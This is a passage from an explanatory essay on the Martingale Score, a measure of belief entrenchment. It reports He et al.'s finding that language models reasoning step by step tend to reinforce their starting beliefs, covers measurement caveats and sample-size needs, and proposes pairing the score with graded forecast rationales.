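The possible changes average out to zero. Probability theorists call a quantity a martingale if its expected future value equals its present value.

To compute the score, He and colleagues take a set of questions and fit a straight line:

later belief − starting belief = β₀ + β₁ × starting belief + error

The Martingale Score is the slope, β₁. If the expected change is zero at every starting belief, the change and the starting belief have zero covariance, so the slope is zero. A positive score means forecasts that start high tend to rise and those that start low tend to fall, which the researchers call belief entrenchment. A negative score means forecasts tend to move back from where they started.

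For example, suppose a forecaster starts at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% on four questions and ends at 14%, 38%, 62% and 86%. The changes are −6, −2, +2 and +6 points, so the slope is 0.2, meaning that each extra 10 points in the starting belief predicts a change 2 points higher. None of the four revisions looks unreasonable alone, but together they suggest that the forecaster mostly looked for reasons to be more confident.

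He et al. tested six language models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on three tasks: forecasting questions from Metaculus and Polymarket, debatable opinions from a Reddit forum, and whether a conference should accept a paper. The models either reasoned step by step or debated a copy of themselves. With step-by-step reasoning, 51 of the 54 combinations of model, task and instructions had positive scores. The average score was 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for paper decisions and 0.103 for opinions. These scores cover a single step of reasoning, so the effect can build up over several steps.

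Telling the models to be critical of their own opinions made little difference. The average score was 0.072 with that instruction and 0.075 without any instruction. In debates about forecasting questions, none of the 18 scores differed significantly from zero, although some were imprecise estimates.

Forecasting setups with scores further from zero also had worse Brier scores. With step-by-step reasoning, a score of zero went with a Brier score slightly better than the 0.25 earned by always answering 50%, and a score of 0.04 went with one worse than 0.25. This is encouraging, but it rests on a few setups built from the same six models, all poor forecasters by current standards. Some setups also included an instruction to argue only for the model's existing view, which could have harmed accuracy in other ways. He and colleagues did not establish the same relationship for paper decisions.

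The score can in principle be computed without a grader or an outcome, but in this study GPT-4o read each step of the reasoning and supplied the probabilities. The prompt asked GPT-4o for its own assessment as an independent observer, so the score may partly measure how persuasive the text was to GPT-4o. GPT-4o's probabilities correlated at 0.88 and 0.72 with those of two people, but each person read only about 20 problems. If forecasters wrote down a probability at each stage, no reader would be needed to supply them.

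Inaccurate readings of a forecaster's beliefs also push the Martingale Score below its true value. If a reading of the starting belief is too high by chance, the next change will tend to look like a fall. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) corrects for this by using earlier readings of the belief. It also adds a test by the economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin, which compares how much beliefs move with how much uncertainty falls. A forecaster who goes from 50% to 70% and back for no good reason can have a Martingale Score of zero but will fail this test.

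A forecaster who never changes their mind also has a score of zero. This could easily happen with language models. When Sarfati and colleagues made a larger forecasting model answer without reasoning, it gave its usual answer on 67% of their main test questions, with almost the same confidence. A good score therefore can't show that the reasoning affected the answer. A positive score has more than one explanation too, because a forecaster who starts out underconfident and then rightly becomes more confident will also score above zero.

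### Combining the score with grades

A single rationale can be graded, but polished writing can raise the grade. Prose doesn't affect the Martingale Score if forecasters report their own probabilities, but the score requires many revisions. If starting beliefs have a standard deviation of 0.3 and revisions have a standard deviation of 0.1, detecting a score of 0.037 takes about 640 independent revisions, while detecting a score of 0.2 takes only about 22. The score is therefore practical for language models, but for people only when the problem it measures is severe.

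An organiser could use grades to screen individual rationales and the Martingale Score to check the forecasters who pass. Someone with high grades and a clearly positive score may be writing good defences of whatever they thought first. For questions about 2050, the organiser could ask for a new forecast every six months and start calculating scores within a few years. Related questions would again be a problem, because a burst of AI progress could raise every forecast about AI. If those forecasts had started higher than the rest, the score would be positive even if everyone had updated sensibly.

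Nobody seems to have tested this combination, but ACE already has the necessary data, because its forecasters revised their probabilities while questions were open. A researcher could calculate each active forecaster's Martingale Score and test whether adding it improves predictions of accuracy that already use the forecaster's average grade and past record. He et al. also suggest using the score as a training objective. A model trained on it alone could reach a perfect score by never revising a forecast, so the training would have to reward accuracy as well.
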